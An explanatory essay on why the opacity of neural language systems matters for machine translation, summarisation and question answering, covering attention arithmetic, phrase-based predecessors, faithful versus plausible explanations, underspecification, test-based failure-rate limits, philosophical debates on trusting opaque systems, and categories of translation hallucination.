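# Why the opacity of neural language systems matters for machine translation, summarisation and question answering

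## What is opaque about a neural system that translates, summarises or answers questions?

Since the mid-2010s, neural networks have become the dominant approach to machine translation, automatic summarisation and question answering, all long-standing goals of natural language processing. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the program's outputs resemble the examples it receives. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, but not what they learn. Many people now rely on the fluent text these systems produce, but neither the users nor the builders can fully say why a given sentence came out as it did. A system is called opaque when people cannot tell, for whatever reason, how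 or why it produced a given output.

Machine translation turns a text into another language while keeping its meaning. Summarisation turns a long text into a short one that keeps what matters. Question answering answers a question in ordinary language, using a document the user supplies or whatever else the system can draw on. The user usually lacks the knowledge needed to check the output. Someone who asks for a translation often cannot read the original, someone who asks for a summary has not read the document, and someone who asks a question does not know the answer.

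A translation, summary or answer is supported if its source text backs its content. A hallucination is fluent output that neither the source text nor the facts support. Researchers often call supported output "faithful", which can confuse readers because the word has a separate, more exact meaning when applied to explanations.

### One sentence through a translator

The German sentence "Die Bank ist neu" is ambiguous because *Bank* can mean a financial institution or a bench, and nothing else in the sentence settles which. An English reader will receive either "The bank is new" or "The bench is new", with no sign that there was an alternative. The steps below are those of the transformer, the network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017 and that most current language systems use. The numbers are invented for illustration, and are far smaller and fewer than real ones.

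The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here the tokens are *Die*, *Bank*, *ist* and *neu*; it would split a rarer word into several pieces. It then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. The vector for *Bank* might be (0.2, −1.1, 0.7, 0.4), though in a real model it would have hundreds or thousands of entries. No engineer decided what the second entry, −1.1, should stand for.

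These vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, and then a block of simple units called neurons transforms each token's vector separately. After a few layers, the vector that began as *Bank* also contains information from *ist* and *neu*.

The translation comes out one token at a time. Suppose the network has already produced "The" and the next token is due. From the English so far it computes a vector called a query, and from each German token a vector called a key. It multiplies query and key entry by entry and adds up the results. With a query of (1.0, 1.5) and a key for *Bank* of (1.0, 1.2), the score is 1.0 × 1.0 + 1.5 × 1.2 = 2.8. To turn the four scores into weights that add up to 1, the network raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. (Real systems scale the scores down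 first.)

| German token | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| Die | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Bank | 2.8 | 0.69 |
| ist | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| neu | 1.4 | 0.17 |

The network combines information from the four tokens in these proportions and passes the result on. A real translation system does this many times in parallel within each layer, with different queries and keys each time.

At the end the network computes one score, *z*, for every token in its vocabulary, and the same formula turns the scores into probabilities:

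p(token) = e^z(token) ÷ (sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary)

If the vocabulary held only three words, scores of 4.0 for "bank", 2.5 for "bench" and 0.7 for "seat" would give probabilities of 0.79, 0.18 and 0.03. The software either picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next position, stopping when it selects a special token that marks the end.

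Anyone who has the weights can read every one of these numbers and redo the arithmetic to arrive at 0.79, but that doesn't explain why "bank" scored 4.0 and "bench" only 2.5. Each score is a sum of products whose factors come from earlier sums of products, and so on back to the weights, which training set through a huge number of tiny adjustments. Perhaps the training texts dealt more with finance than with furniture, or perhaps *neu* appeared more often near banks than near benches. One can find out whether "bench" would win in "Die Bank ist frisch gestrichen" ("freshly painted") by running the model, but not by looking at the numbers. A useful explanation would be much shorter than the calculation and would let a person predict what happens in the next case.

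Attention weights provide at most part of such an explanation. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) reproduces a well-known picture from the 2014 work by Bahdanau and colleagues that introduced attention. It shows the weights pairing English words with their French counterparts, even where the order changes, as in "European Economic Area". In the toy example, a weight of 0.69 on *Bank* shows which word the network was translating, but not why it chose one sense over the other. More generally, according to several studies cited in *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)* (Ferrando, 2021), attention weights do not reliably show which input words mattered to the output.

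Finding a piece of information inside the network does not show that the output depends on it. Belinkov and Glass describe an experiment in which Vanmassenhove and colleagues predicted the tense of a sentence from a translation system's internal vectors about 90% of the time. The system's translations had the correct tense only 79% of the time.

### What people could inspect in the older systems

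Before neural networks, the leading approach was phrase-based statistical translation. Its core was a phrase table, a list of short source phrases with their possible translations and a probability for each. The probability was a ratio of counts. If *die Bank* occurred 1,000 times in a collection of human translations, and the translators wrote "the bank" 700 times and "the bench" 250 times, the table listed 0.70 and 0.25 (these figures are also invented). The system combined such entries with a score for how natural the English sounded and a penalty for reordering, and output the combination with the best total.

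An engineer who wanted to know why "bank" appeared in a translation could find its entry in the table and trace it to the sentence pairs it came from. For a customer who made garden furniture, the engineer could raise the value of the entry for "bench" and roughly predict the effect.

Older summarisers were mostly extractive. They scored each sentence of a document on features such as its position and the frequency of its words, then copied out the highest-scoring ones. Such a summary could still mislead by omitting something or by separating a pronoun from its noun, but a reader could find every sentence in the original and read the text around it. Search-based question answering retrieved a passage and displayed it with its source. The ranking formula might be a trade secret, but the reader could still see the evidence and draw the answer from it.

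Statistical translation systems were only partly transparent. Belinkov and Glass say that one could "in theory" observe how much importance a statistical model assigned to readable features such as word classes, but they doubt that this was feasible for every kind of model. A phrase table could hold millions of entries, and the system chose a translation by searching through a great many combinations. Most users never saw any of this, so the advantage was to engineers, who could trace a particular output back through named steps.

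Some of that loss can be measured through word alignment, the task of identifying which source word produced each word of the translation. Researchers score alignments by their error rate against ones marked by hand. For German to English, Ferrando reports an error rate of 21% for GIZA++, a standard statistical alignment tool. One method that extracts alignments from a neural translator by measuring its sensitivity to each input word had an error rate of 36.4%, and a refined use of attention reduced this to 25%. Statistical systems tended to align words better than neural systems but translate less well.

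Neural systems replaced phrase-based ones because they translated better. When Google moved its translation service to a neural system in 2016, Yonghui Wu and colleagues at the company reported that it cut translation errors by 60% on average compared with the phrase-based system, in side-by-side human ratings of simple, isolated sentences. Much of the gain comes from the network's ability to use the whole sentence when choosing each word, which also makes it opaque. A phrase table deals with a few words at a time, so a clue at the far end of the sentence has little influence on the choice between "bank" and "bench". In a neural network, each output word may depend on every input word through a vast number of weights, so there is no longer a table entry to look up.

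Summarisation and question answering changed in the same way. A neural summariser can merge and rephrase sentences, which makes summaries shorter and smoother but leaves no copied sentence for a reader to search for in the source. A neural question-answering system can write a direct answer without showing the passage that earlier systems returned.

One general language model now often does all three jobs. The user puts an instruction ("Translate this into English", "Summarise this report") and a source text into a single input, and the model continues the text token by token, as described above, using the same weights for every task. Developers train a general model on an enormous body of text, so its weights contain memorised knowledge, meaning what the model stored during training rather than what is in the text it is given. This complicates its output much more than it did that of dedicated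 translation systems. When a general model summarises a company's annual report, a sentence about the company's debts may come from the report or from memorised knowledge, and the reader cannot tell which from the summary alone. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software first fetches passages and the model then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. This gives the reader a passage to consult, but the model still writes the answer by the same opaque process.

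### Secrecy, lack of expertise and the nature of the model

People fail to understand these systems for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016).

The most familiar kind of opacity is deliberate secrecy, which companies use to protect a commercial advantage or to stop people from gaming their systems. Users of a commercial translation service do not see the model's weights, its training data or any instructions that the provider adds to the input.

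Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle to understanding. Reading code, let alone a network's weights, takes specialist training, so even a fully published system remains opaque to a hospital interpreter or a judge without that training.

Burrell's remaining form of opacity comes from the model itself and affects even experts with full access. The model calculates in very many dimensions, which does not match the scale and style of human reasoning. One of her examples was a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two closed loops, but the network does not break the task into parts like loops and bars, so inspecting its internal units does not produce that kind of explanation.

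Many developers now publish the weights of their models, which removes secrecy about the network itself. The training data often stays secret, so an outsider who suspects that a system produced "bank" because it was trained on too much financial news cannot check by counting examples, as the engineer with the phrase table could. Publication does not make anyone an expert, but it lets independent experts study the model and tell others what they find. It does not reduce the opacity that comes from the nature of the model.

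These systems are opaque even to developers who have full access to them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes what its researchers see inside such systems as "vast matrices of billions of numbers", and says it is not obvious exactly how these do their work. Part of the difficulty is the models' size. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) notes that parameter counts now reach the trillions, and that large models show behaviours absent from small ones, which no single theory yet covers.

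### Explanations, faithful and plausible

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs, and the word also names the research that tries to increase it. An explanation is an account of why a system produced a given output. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local interpretability, which means understanding the reasons for a specific decision, from global interpretability, which means being able to follow the model's whole logic through to every possible outcome. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, offers both because anyone can follow its branches. For the translator, a local explanation would give the reason "bank" appeared in a particular sentence, while a global one would cover every ambiguous German noun and everything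 else the system translates. Someone who has to act on a translation mostly needs a local explanation.

People easily confuse two ways an explanation can be good. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing.

They use an invented case to show that an explanation can be useful without accurately describing how the model works. In it, a system accompanies each output with a heat map, a copy of the input text with the supposedly important words highlighted. The designers have rigged the system to highlight random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon find the first kind of map more convincing, so they accept more of the correct outputs and reject more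 of the wrong ones. The heat maps would pass any test of usefulness, even though every one of them is wrong about what influenced the model.

So asking people whether an explanation looks right doesn't test whether it is faithful. If they could tell, they would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out comparison with human-made answer keys for the same reason, which matters for the alignment scores above. An error rate of 25% against hand-marked alignments measures agreement with what people think a translator should attend to. If a network produced "new" mainly because of the English words it had just written, with little help from *neu*, a faithful explanation would show this and would therefore score badly.

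Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model requires changing the model's input or its internal workings. In one common test, researchers delete the words that an explanation marks as most important and see whether the output changes. If it stays the same, the explanation probably identified the wrong words. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the test assumes that each word contributes separately, which is doubtful for a network that mixes information between words at every layer.

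Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect anyone to find a strictly faithful explanation. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will diverge from what the model does on some inputs. They argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. The degree needed depends on how the explanation will be used. In their high-stakes example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none in that situation.

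By the end of 2026 researchers could say a good deal about the parts of a large model but much less about why it produced a particular output. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay for the AI startup Goodfire, Nick Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also argue that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. By contrast, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand under 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review.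 The two figures probably measure different things, since labelling each neuron does not explain how thousands of them jointly produce one word. That explanation must also cover more neurons in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that keeping predictions almost unchanged takes a smaller share of a larger model's neurons for each token, but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Barez and colleagues conclude that current methods leave many behaviours without a full explanation and are hard to apply to the largest models. Leading teams at Google DeepMind (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025) and Anthropic (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026) have meanwhile turned from seeking complete understanding to narrower, more practical goals.

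## Is a high test score enough reason to trust a system nobody can explain?

Developers judge systems that translate, summarise and answer questions mainly by scoring their outputs on examples that were not used in training. If the score is high, a hospital or a law firm may reasonably ask what an explanation would add.

### Goals that nobody can write down in full

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave a well-known answer, which comes down to four steps:

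1. People want more from a system than its test score measures, such as safety or fairness.
2. For many tasks, nobody can state these wishes completely or test for all of them.
3. Someone who can see the reasoning behind an output can check it against wishes that nobody managed to state.
4. So people need explanations where the problem is incompletely specified.

Incompleteness in this sense is different from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the uncertainty in a missile's estimated position and include it in their calculations. A translation company can do the same if it knows its system gets 2% of tenses wrong. But if the company has never thought to check whether the system turns "may" into "must" in contracts, its specification is incomplete, and none of its error figures will cover that mistake.

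A translation system is trained to match example translations token by token, but users want it to preserve meaning, and what counts as preserving meaning differs between a poem, a contract and a dosage instruction. Nor can anyone test the system on every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens, and although nearly all are nonsense, the sensible ones are still far too many to test.

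Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanations are unnecessary when a system's mistakes have no significant consequences, or when people have studied and used the system enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are ad servers, postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance.

An explanation lets a person check a system's reasoning only if it is faithful to that reasoning, and people cannot tell whether it is by looking at it. This weakens the case for explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves call explanations one of several ways to make gaps in a specification visible. Better tests might be another.

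### What people want from an explanation

Whether better tests would be enough depends on why someone wants an explanation. Zachary Lipton's 2016 essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes five motives: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness.

Lipton points out that if trusting a translation system only means expecting it to perform well, then a sufficiently accurate one deserves trust and interpretability serves no purpose. But a user may also care which sentences the system gets wrong. It is easier to hand work over to a system that errs on sentences people also find hard than to one that makes as many mistakes but drops "not" from simple sentences. Testers can check which sentences a system gets wrong, and whether people find them hard too, by comparing its errors with those of human translators, without examining the model's internals.

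Transferability is a system's ability to work in conditions that differ from those of its test. A hospital relies on it, for example, when it uses a translator tested on news articles for its discharge letters. Lipton's example is a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, those patients might have lost the treatment that kept them alive. Testing the translator on real discharge letters would resolve most of the concern about it. It is harder to test in advance for changes caused by using the system, such as doctors treating asthma patients less aggressively.

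Testing can only partly establish whether a system is fair. Suppose an employer uses a summariser to shorten job references. An average quality score will not show whether the summariser omits more of women's achievements than men's. Testers can swap the names and pronouns in a reference and compare the two summaries, but they will find only the biases they think to test for.

The remaining motives are about learning something. A researcher might ask a question-answering system which drugs cause birth defects, hoping that the patterns it absorbed from medical papers point to causes. But training rewards associations, and two things may be associated because of a third that nobody recorded. Researchers could still inspect the model for hypotheses to test in a proper study, which they cannot get from a test score. Informativeness is a more everyday need. Someone who reads a summary of an annual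 report wants to understand the company, and seeing the paragraph behind each statement may be enough. Lipton notes that an interpretation can be informative without revealing anything about how the model works internally.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A single test score can mislead even someone who only wants good performance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out test data. Training searches a large class of models for one with low expected error on data like the training data. If many models come close to the minimum, we can tell from the score that the chosen model is one of them, but not which one, and they may behave differently on other data.

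Underspecification can make two models with the same design and the same data go wrong in different ways. Flawed data, by contrast, tends to teach any model trained on it the same bad lesson. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought cancerous, because the marks did predict cancer in those images.

D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT, which has 340 million parameters, five times from scratch, then adapted each copy to each task 20 times. The resulting 100 models for each task differed only in their random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that determine things like the starting weights. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test for this task, all 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4%.

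The researchers then gave the models stress tests, which probe particular behaviours. One of them, HANS, contains sentence pairs that share most of their words although the second does not follow from the first. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" would be such a pair. A model that takes shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other fails on these. Scores on most of the stress tests varied far more than the one-point spread on the standard test, and the standard scores did little to predict them. On a scale where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically and 0 means no relation, the standard test's correlation was 0.07 with HANS and 0.40 with a test containing spelling errors.

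Another task was to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The models' accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation between each model's preferences and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The researchers measured this correlation in sentences where the grammar alone settled the answer. A translation system has to make a related choice when it turns the Turkish pronoun *o*, which can mean "he" or "she", into English, and two systems with the same score could differ in how often they choose "he" for a doctor.

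These models were small by current standards and sorted sentences rather than writing them, so the spreads don't show how large the problem is in a translator of 2026. Still, a provider that retrains its system and reaches the same score has not shown that the new version behaves like the old one. D'Amour and colleagues recommend more testing of each required behaviour on the particular trained model that people will use. Underspecification is therefore a good argument against relying on one number, but only an indirect argument for interpretability, which could help testers work out what else to test.

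### What 3,000 clean tests rule out

More testing runs into a limit of its own. Suppose a translator makes no serious error in 3,000 test sentences. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that one test goes well is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* independent tests all go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians take as the upper limit, at 95% confidence, the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

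(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at 3 ÷ 3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million sentences a day would have 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests do not rule out 10,000.

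| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day in 10 million sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 |

Translation hallucinations have disappeared on some benchmarks. One failure among the 3,000 sentences would raise the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1 in 630, or nearly 16,000 failures a day.

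All of this assumes the tests are independent. If the 3,000 sentences come from 100 documents, and a system that misreads a document's subject tends to make errors throughout it, the sample is closer to 100 tests than to 3,000. A system that makes no errors on the sample could then still go wrong in 3% of documents.

Relying on the score also assumes that the test sentences are a random sample of what users will send. Benchmarks rarely are, and even a random sample contains few examples of rare kinds of text. If 1 sentence in 100 gives a medicine dose, about 30 of the 3,000 test sentences will involve doses. The system could translate all 30 correctly and still have a failure rate of nearly 10% on such sentences. The average score also does not show whether an error is a clumsy phrase or a tenfold overdose.

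Whoever marks the tests must also recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 20,000 a day. The system must also stay the same, so a clean record for last month's version does not cover this month's.

This uncertainty doesn't come from opacity, since it would also apply to a human translator with 3,000 flawless sentences. Opacity matters because it rules out the alternative to sampling, which is to inspect the system directly. The engineer who maintained a phrase table could search it for every entry containing *Bank*, including entries that no test sentence had ever used. With a neural translator, people mostly have to run more sentences and check the results.

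### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

People who put accuracy ahead of explanation find their best examples in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Confident explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene early because, among people at high risk of lung cancer, those who took it developed cancer and died more often.

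If explanations in medicine are so often wrong, a hospital that rejects the more accurate of two systems because it is harder to explain may be letting patients die for an explanation that could be false. On this view, the pneumonia model correctly predicted who would die *given the usual treatment*, and the danger lay in using it to answer a different question. Hospitals would then need to establish what such a system is accurate for, through trials against the best alternative, and use it only for that. They would not need to know how it works inside.

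That is a convincing case against a general rule that every system must be explainable, but how far it extends to language systems is less clear. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that aspirin works the same way from one year to the next, while many algorithms change as they take in new information. The world can change too. They imagine a system that learns to diagnose severe cancer more readily in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may overdiagnose people from that postcode. Some would have unnecessary surgery, which is hard to notice because an unnecessary operation looks much like a successful one.

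Regulators approve a drug for a stated condition and dose after trials that measure what happens to patients. They could assess a fixed version of a translator in a similar way if it were restricted to one pair of languages and one kind of document. A general language model accepts any text and any instruction, so it has no stated use for them to approve. Its benchmark scores also usually measure the quality of the text rather than what happens to the people who rely on it.

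### Whether interpretability is the right goal

Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a "black box problem". In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she objects that "interpretable" and related words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. Pedeferri (2021), who summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, draws from it a distinction between the causes of an output and a justification for it. Someone who asks a person why they gave an answer does not want to hear how their neurons fired. Krishnan also regards interpretability as a means to ends such as fairness and reliability. She thinks people should pursue those ends directly, since other means may serve them too.

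She is largely right about the accuracy of a single output. The German text and the facts about German justify translating *Bank* as "bench", and a bilingual reader can check both without knowing anything about attention weights. The same goes for a summary and its document. *Justifiability and AI* takes up a relevant distinction from the philosophy of action, between the reasons that move someone to act and the reasons that count in favour of the act. Whether an output is supported depends on the second kind.

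Knowing what caused an output matters more when judging whether the next one will be right. If a translator chose "bench" because the word for "new" stood nearby, the choice may be right today and wrong in another sentence, and a justification of today's translation will not reveal that. Checking by a bilingual reader is also little help to a user who asked for a translation because no such reader was available. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for giving up the concept of interpretability, and these two difficulties suggest that it still has some use.

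### Reliability without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a position called computational reliabilism. On this view, a person may justifiably believe a system's result if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody can follow its workings. In their example, medical staff may trust a chemotherapy dose calculated by an opaque program because the program has proved reliable.

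Four signs of reliability come from earlier work by Durán and Formanek. For a translation system, *verification and validation* would mean comparing its output with known good translations and with results in real use. *Robustness analysis* would mean checking that small, irrelevant changes to a sentence do not alter its translation. The other two signs are a *history of successful and unsuccessful use* and the *judgement of experts*, in this case bilingual specialists. Someone who cannot read the source language can use all four by relying on people who can.

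Durán and Jongsma also argue that making an algorithm transparent only moves the problem of trust to the explanation. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first, the user has to trust that the heat map is right about the first program, and if the second program is opaque too, nothing has been gained. This argument works well against explanations that people accept because they look right. It is weaker against explanations that researchers have tested by changing the input or the model's internal workings, because those tests give independent evidence about the explanation, of the kind a reliabilist should accept.

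Véliz and colleagues point out that Durán and Jongsma also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliabilism does not require it. They also raise a practical objection that people tend to overestimate the reliability of automated advice, so a system could deserve moderate trust and receive far too much. They wonder whether transparency would protect against this, but offer no evidence that it does. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list the merits of reliabilism as an alternative to transparency among their critics' common worries.

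Their most useful concession is that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. In their example, an algorithm reliably warns that a premature baby has a raised risk of infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both would say they were putting safety first. Véliz and colleagues add that an opaque recommendation may contain a value judgement that neither doctor nor patient can see, such as how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. A summary of a patient's treatment options could have the same fault. Every sentence might be accurate while the selection favours longer life over comfort, and a measure of accuracy would not detect this.

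Reliabilism shows that people can have good grounds for believing the output of an opaque system, but those grounds concern the system's overall reliability rather than any particular output. If a translation system is right 99.9% of the time, each user has a good reason to believe the translation they receive, and the one in a thousand who receives a wrong translation has the same reason to believe it.

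### Human decisions are opaque too

People also trust human translators, doctors and judges, whose brains nobody can inspect. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold machines to a standard people could not meet. A loan officer may turn down an untidy applicant on first impressions and then sincerely give some other reason. People are often mistaken about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. Psychological research lends some support to the charge of a double standard. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues found that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), the team thinks this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide.

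Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, but they object to demands for a system's inner workings. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, that reason is a good explanation, and a complete record of her brain activity would be useless to her friends. They think algorithms should offer explanations at the same level. They criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. They fear that such a rule would keep the best systems out of the fields with most to gain from them.

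Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people are no more transparent than machines, but argues that they are opaque in different ways. Human thinking evolved slowly and is much the same from person to person, so people have long experience of how it fails. AI systems change quickly, and their designers train them on different data for different goals. A client knows roughly what mistakes a tired human translator makes, such as skipping a line or confusing two similar words, and would not expect a fluent paragraph about something else. This argument depends on the factual claim that machine failures are less predictable than human ones. The BERT experiment gives that claim some support, since models that differed only in their seeds had different weaknesses. The argument would probably lose its force for a particular system once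 people had used it long enough to know how it fails as well as they know how a colleague does.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, openly defend the double standard. Their example is Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8 that crashed in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the angle of the aircraft, and the flight-control software pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, investigators needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply would not have helped them. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people have a greater responsibility to understand algorithms than brains, because they choose how to design algorithms and can change them, which they cannot do with brains. Peng (2017), in *When do we need interpretability?*, similarly observes that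 a lack of interpretability is fine until something goes wrong and somebody has to fix it.

This reply works for flight software, because engineers wrote its rules and can read them. It is harder to apply to a neural translator. Its designers know the full architecture, but describing it would not explain why the translator chose "bench". A provider can disclose the training data, version history and known faults, and the argument from responsibility is a good reason to require that. Zerilli and colleagues are right that it would be unreasonable to expect an account of the inner workings behind every sentence, which no human translator could give either.

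### Using an interpretable model instead

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that when the stakes are high, designers should build models people can understand instead of using opaque ones and trying to explain them afterwards. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a simple rule: 2 points for each late payment in the past year, 1 point if debts exceed half of income, and refusal at 4 points or more. An applicant with one late payment and debts above that limit scores 3. If the bank's records wrongly show two late payments, the score rises to 5 and the bank refuses the loan, but the applicant can find the mistake and work out that the loan should have been approved. The rule is the model itself, so there is no separate explanation that could misrepresent it.

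In the 2019 journal version of *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin and David Carlson write in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing advertisements, and that most people who use it never try to build an interpretable model. They doubt that any high-stakes decision requires a black box.

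Her advice suits the loan because the inputs are a few named facts and the output is yes or no. Open-ended text has neither feature. A readable rule for *Bank* could give 3 points to "bench" if the sentence mentions paint and 3 to "bank" if it mentions money, but a translation system would need rules like this for tens of thousands of words and for the ways they combine. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* argues that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

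The history of machine translation also counts against Rudin's view, since neural translators displaced the more readable phrase-based ones by making fewer errors. The trade-off between readability and accuracy was real, but Rudin denies only that it is *necessary*, and someone may yet build a translator that is both readable and accurate. Her field has concentrated on other problems. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, lists ten technical challenges. Two concern disentangling the inside of neural networks, but none is text generation.

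The advice is more useful for deciding whether a task needs generated text at all. A clinic that explains the same operation to many patients can have a human translate a fixed set of sentences once. A court can shorten a witness statement with an extractive summary and check each sentence against the original. A benefits office can use a language model to extract income and household size from a letter. The model is still opaque, but a clerk can check those two facts against the letter before the office applies a published rule to decide the claim.

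### When testing is enough

This question hardly matters for many everyday uses. If a menu is mistranslated, a tourist may order the wrong dish. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a system need not be explainable when its mistakes are as harmless as this.

Where mistakes matter, testing alone can still be enough, but only under fairly strict conditions. People must be able to define a failure and recognise one. The test texts must come from the same source as the texts the system handles in use, and include enough of the rare and dangerous kinds to set a separate upper limit on the failure rate for those. The fewer failures users can tolerate, the more tests are needed, and the version in use must be the one that passed. Somebody must keep checking samples in case the texts change. The people affected must need only a correct output, not a reason they could dispute.

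A weather service that translates short storm warnings could meet all of these conditions. It can freeze the model, have bilingual forecasters mark its translations of 30,000 past warnings, and keep checking a few each day. A hospital that pastes discharge letters into a general language model meets almost none of them. The letters vary widely, the provider may replace the model without notice, and a patient who reads "twice a day" cannot know that the doctor wrote "every two days".

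## What goes wrong in machine translation when the reader cannot check it?

A patient with a translated discharge letter can tell whether it reads well, but usually cannot compare it with the English original. The doctor who pasted the English into a translation service cannot read the translation, so can't judge even how well it reads. Taira, Kreger and colleagues ran into this problem while preparing *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (2021). Google Translate had set their Farsi worksheet from left to right instead of right to left, and the first volunteer could not read it.

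Fluency is a poor guide to accuracy, because a hallucination can read as well as a correct translation. Feeling reassured by a translation is not evidence that it is right. *Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in healthcare, reports that patients often find even imperfect AI interpreting reassuring, while clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance.

### Output with no basis in the source

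An ordinary translation error, such as a wrong tense, still starts from something in the original. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (2022) reserves the word "hallucination" for severe errors that are detached from the source, meaning that the source does not support the content. The categories come from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, who had professional translators annotate 3,415 German-English translations by a dedicated neural system. Invented translations of "Die Bank ist neu" illustrate them:

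| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | The output repeats a word or phrase | The bank is new new new new new |
| Strongly detached | The source does not support a large part of the output | The bank is new and will open to customers in May |
| Fully detached | The source supports none of the output | The minister arrived in Vienna on Tuesday |

Anyone can see that the oscillating output is wrong, but a reader would need to read German or know what the text should be about to recognise the other two.

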